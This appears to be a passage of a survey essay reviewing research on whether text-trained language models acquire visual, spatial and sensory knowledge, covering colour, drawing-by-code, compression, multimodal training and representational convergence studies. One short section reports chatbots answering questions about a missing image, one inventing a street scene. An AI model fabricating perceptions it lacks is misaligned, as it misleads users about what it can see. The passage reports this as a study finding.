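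In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples. This is a small case of the unpaired matching that Bender and Koller considered an absurdly unfair test.

Othello is an unusually favourable case, because whether a move is legal always depends on the board. In ordinary text, few words depend on exactly where something is, so a model gains less from using a map, even if it has one. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes an experiment by Lepori and colleagues in which the prompt was a random walk between connected points in a hidden layout. Language models came to encode the layout in their activations, where a probe would have detected it, but largely failed to use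 it.

### Colours

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, tested whether language models recover the relations between colours. They used BERT and two similar models, which learn from text by filling in or checking individual words instead of predicting the next one. To represent human perception, they took 330 colour samples that 51 English speakers had named and placed them in a space where the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look.

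The researchers put common colour words into identical sentences, such as "the skirt is red", and recorded the activations. For each pair of words, they compared how similar the activations were with how similar the colours look. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if both similarities ranked the pairs in the same order, was 0.24 at BERT's best layer. When they assigned the colours to the words at random, the correlation was no longer significant.

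They also trained a linear probe to predict each sample's position in the colour space from the activations for its names. To account for what the probe could learn on its own, they trained it again with the samples shuffled and subtracted the second score from the first. The difference was 0.76 for BERT, 0.72 for simple word vectors, and about 0.71 for a table of how often each colour word occurs near other words. Most of what the probe found was therefore available from co-occurrence alone, as in the invented table of colour pairs.

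Larger models did somewhat better. The rank correlation rose from 0.08 in the smallest version of BERT to 0.24 in the largest, with a slight dip in between, and the probe's score rose from 0.73 to 0.76. How people use a word seems to matter too. The match with human perception was worse for words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "red" in "Red Army", and better for words that describe many different things.

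### Directions from a few examples

Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested whether a model could connect such relations to something outside ordinary sentences. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) describes how they built small grids of text characters, in which the position of one special character corresponded to a word such as "left" or "northeast". The prompt included grids for a few of these words, and the model had to name the direction in new grids. In one version, according to *Evaluating Spatial Understanding of Large Language Models* (2023), the examples covered directions such as north and east, and the test covered others, such as south and west.

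GPT-3 managed this and smaller models did not, which is why the task appears on Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities. GPT-3 also succeeded when the researchers rotated the grids. In a rotated grid, north may be on the right, so the model has to work out the rotation from the examples and apply it to the other directions, rather than rely on how people normally use the words. Similarly, naming two suitable samples in the colour ring determines the names of the rest. GPT-3 also did well on a similar test that connected colour words to numerical colour codes.

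Using directions to solve problems is harder. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2025) tested 28 models on 5,760 questions generated from six templates. Each question describes a situation and asks for a compass direction. Even the newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, could not reliably answer all of the questions.

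*Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026) gave models the coordinates, distances and compass bearings in the prompt, so they only had to connect these numbers to concepts such as "near" and "north". Their performance was still weak and inconsistent, so a lack of geographical facts was not the only problem.

### Drawing by code

In 2023, Bubeck and colleagues reported that an early version of GPT-4 could draw a unicorn by writing code in TikZ, a language for making figures in scientific documents. They also had GPT-4 explore a small map by giving commands such as "left" and "up", with a person describing the result of each move. GPT-4 kept track of every location and then drew the map with a program. *Evaluating Spatial Understanding of Large Language Models* points out that Bubeck and colleagues tried only one map.

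A model might produce a single drawing by copying code from its training data, so Sharma, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) tested drawing on a much larger scale in *A Vision Check-up for Language Models*. They asked GPT-4 and two versions of GPT-3.5, the older of which they call Davinci, to draw 1,500 arrangements of shapes, 1,000 common objects and 1,000 scenes by writing code in four programming languages. They scored each drawing by how highly CLIP, a separate network that measures how well a caption fits an image, ranked the right caption among all the captions. These rankings agreed well with people's judgements.

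The models drew recognisable scenes, including a row of bicycles and a birthday cake in the shape of a car. Scores fell as the subjects became more complex. Most drawings lacked texture, objects often didn't touch where they should, and all the models had trouble drawing digits. Newer models produced more realistic pictures than older ones. GPT-2 and Llama 2 70B could not reliably write drawing code that ran. But Llama 2 70B encodes the locations of thousands of places, so failing to draw doesn't show that a model lacks spatial knowledge.

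### Recognising and correcting drawings

Sharma and colleagues tested recognition with drawing code that no model had seen. They asked people to sketch objects and scenes in two minutes and recorded every stroke as code. Unlike most code on the internet, this code had no comments or variable names that might reveal the subject. The model read the code and chose one of five descriptions.

| | Objects recognised | Scenes recognised |
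|---|---|---|
| Davinci | 13.6% | 22.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 22.8% | 38.0% |
| GPT-4 | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Guessing | 20% | 20% |

The test used only 162 object drawings and 113 scene drawings, so small differences in score could be due to chance. GPT-4 recognised about 38 of the object drawings, and guessing would get about 32 right. Only GPT-3.5's score on scenes is clearly better than chance, and GPT-4 scored no better than chance on the same scenes. The results therefore give no evidence that newer models are better at recognising drawings, although they are better at drawing.

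These models often failed to recognise things they could draw, whereas a person who can draw a bicycle can normally recognise one. Sharma and colleagues found that the failures involved unusual depictions. One explanation is that a model can draw an object by following a standard recipe, such as two circles and a frame for a bicycle, but to recognise someone else's sketch it has to work out what shape the strokes make together.

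But the models can do more than repeat a fixed recipe. Sharma and colleagues repeatedly showed each model its own code, told it that the drawing was inaccurate, and asked how it could do better, without ever showing it the picture. The drawings improved, and after 20 rounds GPT-3.5 was nearly as good as GPT-4. Revising improved the drawings more than choosing the best of 20 independent attempts did, so the improvement did not come only from having more tries.

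### A vision system trained on the drawings

Sharma and colleagues also used the drawings to train a vision network from scratch. They blended the models' roughly 80,000 pictures into 1.3 million training images, from which the network learned without labels. To test it on real photographs, they kept the network fixed and trained a single added layer to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images.

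| Images used to train the network | Photographs classified correctly |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 4% |
| Fractals | 24% |
| Drawings by language models | 36% |
| Textures and patterns from 21,000 human-written programs | 45% |
| Those programs and the drawings together | 46% |
| Real photographs of places | 56% |

A network trained only on pictures drawn by language models learned features that help to classify real photographs. However, images from the human-written programs worked better alone than the drawings did, even though they show abstract patterns rather than objects. Fractals helped too. A network can therefore learn much of what this test requires, such as detecting edges and textures, from images that contain no information about what frogs or bicycles look like. Adding the drawings to the images from the human-written programs also raised the score by only about one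 percentage point. The drawing experiments themselves are better evidence than this test that the language models know what things look like.

### Judging sensations

Another approach is to ask a model how things look, sound or taste, and compare its answers with people's. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate how similar two stimuli are, based on written descriptions such as the hex codes that web pages use for colours. Each prompt also included three pairs with people's similarity ratings.

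The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.92 for pitch and 0.89 for both loudness and colour. The correlations were lower for spoken consonants (0.57), taste (0.54) and timbre, the difference in sound between instruments such as the oboe and the cello (0.42). On pitch and consonants, GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as two halves of the human group agreed with each other. The human ratings for pitch and consonants were new, so the models could not have memorised them.

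The ratings also had some of the structure of human perception. People hear two notes an octave apart as especially similar, and the models' ratings peaked at that distance. The colour ratings formed the colour wheel.

The three highest correlations were for pitch, loudness and colour, which can be described well with a few numbers. A model can judge loudness by comparing decibels, and a hex code gives the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour. Music textbooks explain octaves, and GPT-4 referred to octaves and harmonic relations when Marjieh and colleagues asked it to justify its pitch ratings. The models may therefore have combined arithmetic with written facts, without having learned anything from subtler patterns in text. Agreement was weaker for taste and timbre, which are harder to reduce to numbers.

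A second experiment is harder to explain by arithmetic. Marjieh and colleagues gave GPT-4 the hex codes of 330 colours and asked it to name them in English and in Russian, which has separate basic words for light and dark blue. GPT-4 grouped the colours differently in the two languages, roughly as native speakers do. Its English names matched people's better than GPT-3.5's did, and GPT-3's matched worst.

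### From abstract to bodily features

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) studied a much wider range of concepts. They had four models rate about 4,400 words that people had already rated on the same 18 scales. Seven of the scales, such as how exciting a flower is, had no direct connection with a particular sense or movement. Six concerned the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five concerned movements of body parts. The researchers describe GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM as trained only on text, and GPT-4 and Google's Gemini as trained on images too.

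For each scale, they tested whether a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other. The table gives the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

| | Abstract and emotional (7 scales) | Sensory (6) | Motor (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The two text-only models didn't reach this standard on any sensory or motor scale. This fits Browning and LeCun's view that much of what people know was never in words. But the standard is demanding, and a model that falls short of it can still know a good deal. When Xu and colleagues combined the scales in each group and compared how words relate to each other, the two OpenAI models did almost as well on the senses as on the abstract scales, but much worse on movement. The Google models did much worse on both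 the senses and movement than on the abstract scales.

*Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) also found that larger models' ratings of the sensory qualities of words were closer to people's, but that every model tested still differed from people more than people differed from each other.

These studies reached different conclusions about whether training on images helps. Xu and colleagues found that the models also trained on images matched people's ratings more closely on scales related to vision. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4's advantage over the earlier models was no greater for colour than for pitch or taste, and concluded that the advantage came from richer training on text. Neither comparison isolates the effect of images, because GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differ in many other ways.

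### Predicting pixels and sound

All these tests use words or code. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) instead gave language models the raw data of photographs and speech recordings as a sequence of values. Data can be compressed more when it is predicted better, so the paper measured how much each model's predictions could compress the data. The images were greyscale patches of 32 by 64 pixels, and each speech clip lasted a fraction of a second.

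Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, compressed the image patches to 43.4% of their original size and the speech to 16.4%. PNG, a standard image format, compressed the patches to 58.5%, and FLAC, an audio format, compressed the speech to 30.3%. These rates leave out the size of the language model, which is also needed to decompress the data. Llama 2 7B takes up 14 times as much space as the whole data set, so compressing data this way tests prediction but isn't a practical way to save space.

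Delétang and colleagues also trained three very small transformers on Wikipedia. A figure above 100% in the table means the model's predictions made the data larger.

| Model | Text | Images | Speech | Random data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 0.2 million parameters | 31% | 194% | 147% | 196% |
| Transformer, 0.8 million | 22% | 185% | 131% | 200% |
| Transformer, 3.2 million | 17% | 216% | 228% | 224% |
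| Llama 2, 7 billion | 9% | 53% | 23% | 103% |

The small models predicted photographs about as badly as they predicted random data. The largest of the three was the best at predicting text but the worst at predicting images and speech, so a better text predictor is not always better at predicting other data. Llama 2, which is over 2,000 times larger than that model, compressed both images and speech.

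*Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (2024) supports the contrast with a larger set of experiments on small transformers. When their training included audio, these models compressed new recordings to 49% of their original size, compared with 54% for FLAC. But they did not beat standard compressors on any kind of data they had not been trained on. The paper contrasts this with the result for large language models.

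Together, the two studies suggest that an ability to predict unfamiliar kinds of data appears somewhere between a few million and a few billion parameters. This may be the clearest case of larger text-trained models gaining a capacity that small ones lack and that extends beyond text. But the large models also trained on far more text, and more varied text, than the Wikipedia extract that Delétang and colleagues gave their small ones. These results don't show whether size or variety made the difference, or whether the change was sudden. Training models of different sizes on the same varied text would help to separate these explanations.

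The ability also need not involve any knowledge of what things look or sound like. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, and a sound wave repeats with small changes. A model that is good at finding patterns in its input can learn these patterns from the first few hundred values and use them to predict the rest, much as an induction head continues a sequence of random words. Delétang and colleagues describe the process as in-context compression.

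### How text-only are text-only models?

Some of these models may not have been trained only on text. Delétang and colleagues say that Chinchilla was trained "primarily" on text. Sharma and colleagues treat GPT-4 as a language model because they did not use GPT-4V, the version that accepts images. But a model that accepts only text may still have learned from images during training. Marjieh and colleagues describe GPT-4 as trained on images, as do Xu and colleagues.

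Some results depend on GPT-4 more than others. GPT-3.5 could also draw, was the only model to recognise scenes clearly better than chance, and improved its drawings without seeing them. The vision network still classified 34% of photographs correctly without GPT-4's drawings. In the study by Marjieh and colleagues, every model's correlation with people was above 0.6 for pitch, loudness and colour. But in the study by Xu and colleagues, all the matches with people on sensory and motor scales came from GPT-4, so they aren't evidence of what text alone can teach.

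The larger difficulty is that "text" includes much more than prose. Sharma and colleagues use the word for every string of characters on the internet, including programs that draw frogs, web pages that give the hex code for turquoise, articles that list a city's latitude and longitude, image captions, and pictures made out of keyboard characters. A program that draws a frog describes a picture, and its author usually adjusted it until the picture looked right. A model trained on many such programs has learned from images written as code, so its ability to draw is less surprising.

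The model still had to combine what it learned from different sources, since few programmers have written code to draw a cake in the shape of a car. Drawing by code is new in the sense that the developers never set it as a target, but it doesn't clearly extend to a kind of data that the model never saw. Training on more text may also improve drawing simply because a larger collection contains more drawing code.

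A direct test would compare two models of the same size, one trained on ordinary web text and the other on the same text with code, coordinates, colour codes and character art removed. None of the studies described here did this. The Othello model had no such material, but it was trained on game moves rather than language.

Among models of ordinary language, BERT comes closest, because Google trained it on books and the prose of Wikipedia. Its colour words had a real but modest fit with human perception. In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025), BERT also had the best overall score, 72%, on a test of sensory contrasts between words. Most other models scored between 50% and 70%, including vision-language models, which did no better than their text-only counterparts. Most models did worse on visual words than on words for the other senses.

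The wording of a prompt can also make a text-only model's knowledge easier to detect. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) found that adding an instruction to "see" to the prompt made such a model's activations more similar to those of a vision encoder, while an instruction to "hear" made them more similar to those of an audio encoder. Tests with neutral prompts may therefore underestimate what text-only models have learned about sights and sounds.

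## How much of a multimodal model's sight comes from its text training?

A language model can learn from text that orange lies between red and yellow, but it can't use that knowledge to say what is in a photograph. Developers give it that ability by connecting it to a vision encoder and training the combined system on pictures. The system draws on both text and images, and researchers have tried to separate the two contributions by varying one and holding the other fixed.

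### Joining an encoder to a language model

The layers of a language model work only with vectors, so they can process any vector of the right length, whether or not it stands for a word. In GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, that length is 4,096 numbers. The projector converts the vision encoder's output into vectors of the right length. Han and colleagues use 576 vectors per picture. The simplest projector is a linear map, in which each output number is a weighted sum of the input numbers.

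The language model receives the image vectors, followed by the vectors for some text, such as "A picture of", and predicts the next token. Training on captioned pictures adjusts the projector to make the true caption more probable. Developers then usually fine-tune the language model too.

The projected vectors don't have to match any real word. They only have to affect the language model's predictions in the right way.

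### An unchanged language model

In *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021) tested how well a language model with seven billion parameters could handle images if it was left unchanged after its text training. They trained a separate vision encoder on about three million captioned images. The encoder learned to turn each image into two vectors that led the language model to produce the caption. They called the system Frozen and tested it on answering questions about photographs, a task its training had not included. In some tests, the prompt began with four solved examples.

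| System | Correct with no examples | Correct with four examples |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 29.5% | 38.2% |
| Frozen with every image blacked out | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| Language model fine-tuned on the captions too | 24.0% | 29.2% |
| Whole system trained from scratch on the captions | 0% | 0% |

The system without any text pretraining failed completely, but it had learned only to write captions, so it may have been unable to answer questions regardless of what it could see. The comparison with blacked-out images is more informative: seeing the picture added only three to five percentage points, because the language model could often guess the answer from the question.

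Frozen gives clearer evidence that facts learned from text carry over to pictures. The captions contained almost no proper names, because the data set's makers had replaced them with general words such as "person". Yet when shown an aeroplane and asked who invented it, Frozen could name the Wright brothers. On a test that requires outside knowledge, Frozen got 12.6% right with four examples, compared with 6.6% for a version with a 400-million-parameter language model trained on the same text. Both scores are low, and a specialised system of the time reached 39.4%.

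A skill learned from text can also carry over to pictures. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues tested Frozen with pictures of two kinds of object, labelled with invented words such as "dax" and "blicket", and asked it for the right word for a new picture. Frozen scored 53.4% after one picture of each kind and 58.9% after five of each, compared with 50% for guessing between the two words. With five kinds of object, it did no better than guessing. The language model had learned from text how to pick up a new word from examples in the prompt, and this skill worked to a small extent when the examples were pictures.

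### A single linear map

Frozen's encoder was trained using the language model's responses, so it could adapt to the language model. Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) prevented this adaptation in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*. They kept already trained image encoders and GPT-J fixed, and trained only a linear map between them on captioned images. Huh and colleagues cite this kind of minimal connection.

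It worked about as well as a more flexible method in which the researchers also trained parts of both networks. With four examples in the prompt, the best combination answered 40.3% of questions about photographs correctly, compared with 41.5% for the more flexible method.

The best combination used CLIP, an encoder trained to match pictures with their captions. CLIP's vectors were therefore already organised partly by how people describe things, so some of the similarity between CLIP and GPT-J could come from CLIP's own training on language. To test this, Merullo and colleagues compared encoders whose training had involved different amounts of language. They also had each system caption pictures of 50 kinds of animal and checked whether the caption named the right animal.

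| Encoder | Trained on | Right animal named | Questions answered, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Images with captions | 59% | 40.3% |
| NF-ResNet-50 | Images with category labels | 43% | 39.2% |
| BEIT | Images alone | 13% | 31.7% |
| NF-ResNet-50, random weights | Nothing | 0.4% | 37.4% |
| None (no image) | – | – | 37.0% |

Language in the encoder's training matters. When the system used a version of BEIT further trained on labelled images, its captions matched human ones about as well as they did with CLIP. With the original BEIT, it did worse on the questions than with no image at all.

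BEIT is still the fairest test of what a text-only model and an image-only model have in common. The system with BEIT named the right animal far more often than the one with an untrained encoder, and its wrong answers were usually animals with similar properties, such as another small furry one. Merullo and colleagues conclude that language models and image models organise broad visual properties in similar ways, but that an encoder needs some help from language to separate categories such as hippos and elephants. Linear probes on the encoders supported the second conclusion, showing that BEIT's vectors contained less of the detail needed to separate categories in the first place.

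The conclusion about similar organisation is less secure, because a linear map is more flexible than it sounds. BEIT's vectors have 1,024 numbers, so a linear map can send up to 1,024 independent vectors to any targets. Naming 50 animals might therefore require only that the encoder keeps them apart and the language model has a word for each. The captions cover many more things than animals, which limits this flexibility, but the experiment doesn't measure by how much. It also used only one language model, so it can't show whether more or different text would have helped.

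### Varying the text and keeping the images the same

Han and colleagues varied the language model's text pretraining, then gave every model the same encoder, captions and visual instructions. They trained models of five sizes on eight amounts of web text, from none to 100 billion tokens. The models with no text pretraining provide the baseline needed to measure a visual prior.

They tested the finished systems on 16 benchmarks in four groups:

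- general questions about what a picture shows
- knowledge questions, such as science and mathematics problems with diagrams
- reading text and charts
- "vision-centric" tasks, such as counting, judging depth and solving visual puzzles

Scores on general and knowledge questions rose steadily with both model size and the amount of training text, while scores on reading text and charts depended mostly on model size. On the vision-centric tasks, small models soon stopped benefiting from more training text, but the largest kept improving.

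To find out which text helps, Han and colleagues trained 16 models with three billion parameters, each on 30 billion tokens from a single source, such as law, food, code or biology. The best models on the vision-centric tasks were trained on text full of reasoning (code, mathematics and academic writing) or text that describes how things look (the arts and food). Code alone can therefore prepare a model for visual puzzles better than many kinds of ordinary prose.

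The model trained on general web pages did best on general questions and on reading text and charts. It also did best on a new test of detecting whether a given object appears in a picture, and its advantage was clearest for objects that fill less than 60% of the image. Han and colleagues suggest that varied web text mentions many small things that other sources leave out.

### Reasoning text and visual description

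A source such as food writing mixes several kinds of content, so Han and colleagues next sorted the text by content. They used another language model to label passages from a pool of 300 billion tokens as reasoning, visual description, both or neither. They trained models on mixes in which one kind of content made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the text.

Raising the share of reasoning text improved the average score on images up to a share of about 75%. Visual description helped at first, but its benefit soon levelled off. A model may still need to read a good deal about how things look. The total was always 30 billion tokens, so even a 25% share came to 7.5 billion tokens of description, and every increase left less room for other useful text.

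In a finer search over 30 mixes, the best average score was 32.7%, from a mix with about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual description. The differences were small. The worst mix, with 50% reasoning and 5% description, scored 30.7%, and a mix with 70% reasoning and 15% description scored 32.6%. Han and colleagues used one random seed, so we can't tell whether 60% reasoning is really better than 70%. The advantage of more description is more reliable, because 15% scored higher than 5% at most levels of reasoning text.

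### Perception and reasoning

Han and colleagues argue that a visual prior has at least two parts. One helps with perception, such as recognising an object or reading a sign, and the other helps with reasoning about what the picture shows. Across 105 models with three billion parameters, scores on general questions correlated with scores on text and charts (0.37), and scores on knowledge questions correlated with scores on vision-centric tasks (0.33). Correlations between scores from different pairs were close to zero or slightly negative. This pattern fits a division into two abilities, but correlations of 0.33 and 0.37 are too modest to establish it.

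A test with other encoders supports the claim about reasoning more strongly. Han and colleagues normally used MetaCLIP, which, like CLIP, learned from captions, but they repeated the experiment with DINOv2 and MAE, which learned from images alone. As the share of reasoning text increased, scores on the reasoning-heavy tasks rose in nearly the same way with all three encoders. The benefit therefore can't come just from a match between the language model and an encoder that already knew about language. On perception tasks, results varied by encoder.

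Han and colleagues also removed examples from the visual training. Removing the perception examples lowered scores most on general questions and on text and charts, while removing the reasoning examples did less harm. They take this as evidence that visual reasoning comes mainly from text and that perception depends more on training with images. But their data contained 1.8 million perception examples and only 0.6 million reasoning examples, so removing the larger set could be expected to do more damage, and the comparison is inconclusive.

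The models also reasoned poorly in absolute terms. Han and colleagues asked them to explain their answers to visual questions and had another language model judge the explanations. As the share of code in pretraining rose from 0% to 100%, the proportion of explanations judged logically sound rose from only 4.5% to 9.5%, and the explanations became about six times as long. The researchers acknowledge that the extra length may also reflect the style of the training data, since code proceeds in long sequences of steps.

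### Answering without looking

In their largest experiment, Han and colleagues trained two models with seven billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. One used the mix that had worked best for language tasks, and the other used a balanced mix with more code, mathematics and academic text. They then gave both models more visual training than in the smaller experiments.

They also tried an odd extra step called blind visual instruction tuning. Before the normal visual training, the model practised on the same kind of questions and answers without the pictures.

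| Model | General | Knowledge | Text and charts | Vision-centric | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language mix | 46.9% | 28.4% | 21.5% | 46.3% | 37.3% |
| Language mix, with blind tuning | 48.2% | 30.3% | 20.8% | 47.0% | 38.2% |
| Balanced mix | 49.6% | 29.0% | 23.6% | 46.6% | 38.6% |
| Balanced mix, with blind tuning | 50.9% | 31.3% | 22.6% | 47.3% | 39.6% |

Blind tuning, in which the models practise without pictures, raised both models' average scores on questions about pictures by 0.9 percentage points. Some of this gain may come from learning the answer format, which lets the normal training focus on images. But the gain was largest on knowledge questions, where a model can often work out the answer from the wording and facts it has already learned. Scores fell on questions about text and charts, which require reading the picture. Han and colleagues therefore conclude that blind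 tuning also teaches the models to take shortcuts.

The balanced mix's advantage was only 1.3 points, and a method that shows the model no additional images can produce an improvement nearly that large. But guessing is unlikely to explain the whole advantage, because the balanced model improved by 2.1 points on text and charts, where blind tuning hurt performance.

The balanced model gained only 0.7 points on knowledge questions and 0.3 on vision-centric tasks, but more than two points on each of the other groups. Judging by the smaller experiments, its additional reasoning text should have helped most with knowledge questions and vision-centric tasks. The model was also better at predicting text. The additional reasoning text may therefore have improved the language model overall, with some benefit to vision, rather than improving visual reasoning specifically.

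Chatbots guess too, not just small research models. Han and colleagues asked a range of chatbots two questions about an image but attached no image. Claude Sonnet 4 pointed out that the picture was missing, but many others chose an answer. Claude Opus 4.1 even described a street with buildings and trees. A high score on a visual benchmark is therefore evidence of sight only to the extent that it exceeds the same system's score without pictures.

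### Seeing "without any training"

Ashutosh, Gandelsman and colleagues (2025) claim in *LLMs can see and hear without any training* that a language model can see without any visual training. Their method, MILS, uses a language model to describe images, video and sound without changing its parameters. The model proposes many captions, a second program scores them, and the model uses the scores to propose better ones. Ashutosh and colleagues report the best captioning results at the time among systems with no training on that task.

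Suppose the photograph shows a dog on a beach. The language model might begin with "a plate of food", "a street at night" and "an animal outdoors". The third gets the highest score, so the next round includes several animals in several places, and after enough rounds the best guess is close to correct. A blindfolded person could identify a picture in the same way if a friend told them how close each guess was.

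In MILS, the scorer is the part that sees the image. According to *Zero-Shot, But at What Cost?* (2025), it is a model like CLIP, with its own vision and text encoders, and it had been trained on images before MILS used it. "Without any training" therefore means without further training. The language model helps by proposing plausible descriptions and improving them, but it never receives the image. The paper also questions the phrase on practical grounds, because the repeated rounds of guessing take a great deal of computation.

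In *Large Language Models Implicitly Learn to See and Hear Just By Reading*, Verma and Pilanci (2025) use a language model's text-trained weights in place of an image or audio network. They feed the model patches of pictures or pieces of sound directly and have it classify the picture or recording. They report that the text-trained weights help, which suggests that some of the processing a network learns from text is useful for other data. But a text-only model has no link between pixels and picture categories, so the system still needs examples that supply one. The improvement may also come from general ways of combining the parts of a sequence rather than from knowledge of what things look like. Large text-trained models can similarly compress photographs by finding patterns in the pixel values.

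### Models that train on images from early on

Developers of the leading closed models disclose little about their training, so open models give a clearer view of recent practice. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released one such open model, Kimi K2.5, in January 2026. The earlier K2 models accepted only text, as Willison (2026) notes in *Kimi K2.5*. For K2.5, Moonshot continued the pretraining with about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images, which is far more visual training than the few million examples that Han and colleagues used.

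Moonshot then fine-tuned K2.5 on text alone and found that this was enough to activate its visual reasoning and its use of tools on images. Adding visual examples written by people at this stage made the model generalise less well. K2.5 had already learned from a vast number of images, so the success of text-only fine-tuning is not evidence that a model can learn to see from text. The text-only stage taught it how to carry out tasks, and it could then apply this to images.

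*Mage-VL* (2026) reports a similar result. The researchers trained a model on images, fine-tuned it on mathematics and code in text form, and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, on tasks with images. The model averaged 54.3% on 24 image benchmarks, higher than with the usual visual fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that visual fine-tuning makes a model forget some of the reasoning it learned from text. Both results are consistent with Han and colleagues' view that reasoning practised in text can help with images, but neither shows what a model could do without the images.

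In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on text and visual data together, with about 520 billion tokens of each. The models learned to predict the next token of text and to generate images and video frames. The researchers started from scratch because, when developers add images to a finished language model, it is hard to tell which abilities come from the new training and which from the old.

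A model trained on text and silent, uncaptioned video predicted ordinary web text slightly better than one trained on the same amount of text alone. But the models needed pictures paired with text to answer questions about images well or generate good images from descriptions. This need for pairing recalls Bender and Koller's learner, which had separate collections of text and photographs, although here every model also received some paired questions and answers before the test.

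Tong and colleagues also fitted scaling laws for text and images and found that vision needs significantly more data than language. The earlier experiments could connect a language model to an encoder with only a few million examples because most of the encoders had already learned from large collections of images. Even the models that Tong and colleagues describe as trained from scratch normally received their images through an encoder, SigLIP 2, that had already learned from captions. When the researchers used raw pixels instead, the models generated worse images but were only a little worse at answering questions about images.

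### What text supplies

The share of a multimodal model's sight that comes from text can't be given as a single percentage, because the contributions of text and images depend on each other. In the Frozen experiment, removing the text pretraining lowered the score with four examples from 38.2% to zero, while removing the images lowered it to 33.3%. By that measure, text contributed 100% of the score and images about 13%, which adds up to more than 100%. The score also depends on answering questions, so a system that can't answer them would score zero even if it could see.

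It is easier to say what text and images each contribute than how much. Text training supplies facts about whatever the picture shows, the ability to follow a question and learn from examples, and probably some of the reasoning needed for counting and visual puzzles. It also supplies a rough organisation of the visual world, although it is uncertain how closely this matches an image model's. Images supply the link between patterns of pixels and words, and most of the fine detail needed to read a chart or tell one animal from another. In every experiment here, some component had learned from images before the system could describe one.

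Training on more text therefore prepares a model better for sight but does not enable it to see. Han and colleagues could measure this preparation because they finished training on text before introducing any images. They note that its effect is hard to isolate when a model is trained on text and images together.

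## Do text models and image models come to represent the world alike as they grow?

A single linear map can connect a language model to a vision encoder trained only on images, so the two may already organise some things in similar ways. Huh and colleagues make a stronger claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks with different training data and objectives are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality" as they grow. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows on a wall. Photographs and sentences correspond to the shadows, and networks trained on either would come to represent the world that casts them.

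The hypothesis claims that models' representations become more alike, and that they converge to a representation of reality. Huh and colleagues describe reality as a probability distribution over events. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align across modalities, but objects that such a distribution is not a representation, so representations can't converge to it. Huh and colleagues' mathematical argument does give an endpoint, a particular set of similarities between events, but only for an idealised world. Experiments so far have mostly tested the first claim.

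### Counting shared neighbours

A language model and a vision model use vectors of different lengths, and the individual numbers in one don't correspond to those in the other. Researchers therefore compare which items each model represents as similar. They give a set of images to the vision model and the images' captions to the language model, then compare each item's nearest neighbours in the two models.

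Suppose one item is a photograph of a dog on a beach, and we look at four neighbours.

| Four nearest images (vision model) | Four nearest captions (language model) |
|---|---|
| **Dog in the surf** | **Dog in the surf** |
| Horse on a beach | Dog show |
| **Child on the sand** | Puppy in a basket |
| Fox in a field | **Child on the sand** |

The two lists share two items out of four, so the score for this photograph is 0.5. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average of these scores over all items. It is 1 if every item has the same neighbours in both models, and about k/n if the models are unrelated, where k is the number of neighbours listed for each item and n is the number of items.

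Huh and colleagues used 1,024 Wikipedia images with their captions and counted ten neighbours for each, so the score expected by chance is about 0.01. They compared three families of language models with several kinds of vision model. For each pair of models, they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest score.

Language models that predicted text better agreed more with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Agreement was highest with CLIP, which was trained on captions, but it also rose for vision models trained without text. More detailed captions raised it too. Language models that agreed more with DINOv2, an image-only model, did better on a test of common sense. As this agreement rose, scores on the GSM8K math word problems stayed low and then climbed, much like the reported emergent abilities.

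The highest score was 0.16, which means that the models shared 1.6 of their ten neighbours on average. That is about 16 times the chance level but far below the maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is due to noise or a real difference between the models.

### Larger models can look more alike by chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways a similarity score can rise with model size even if the models have nothing in common.

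Long vectors can make two models look more alike than they are. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common alternative to counting neighbours, compares the similarities between all pairs of items at once. When the vectors contain thousands of numbers and there are only about a thousand items, some patterns match by accident. For unrelated models, the expected CKA score grows roughly in proportion to vector length divided by the number of items. In this test, that ratio went as high as eight.

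The other is the number of layers. Comparing a 24-layer model with a 32-layer one gives 768 pairs of layers, while comparing a 40-layer model with an 80-layer one gives 3,200. The highest of 3,200 scores will usually be higher than the highest of 768, even if all the scores are due to chance.

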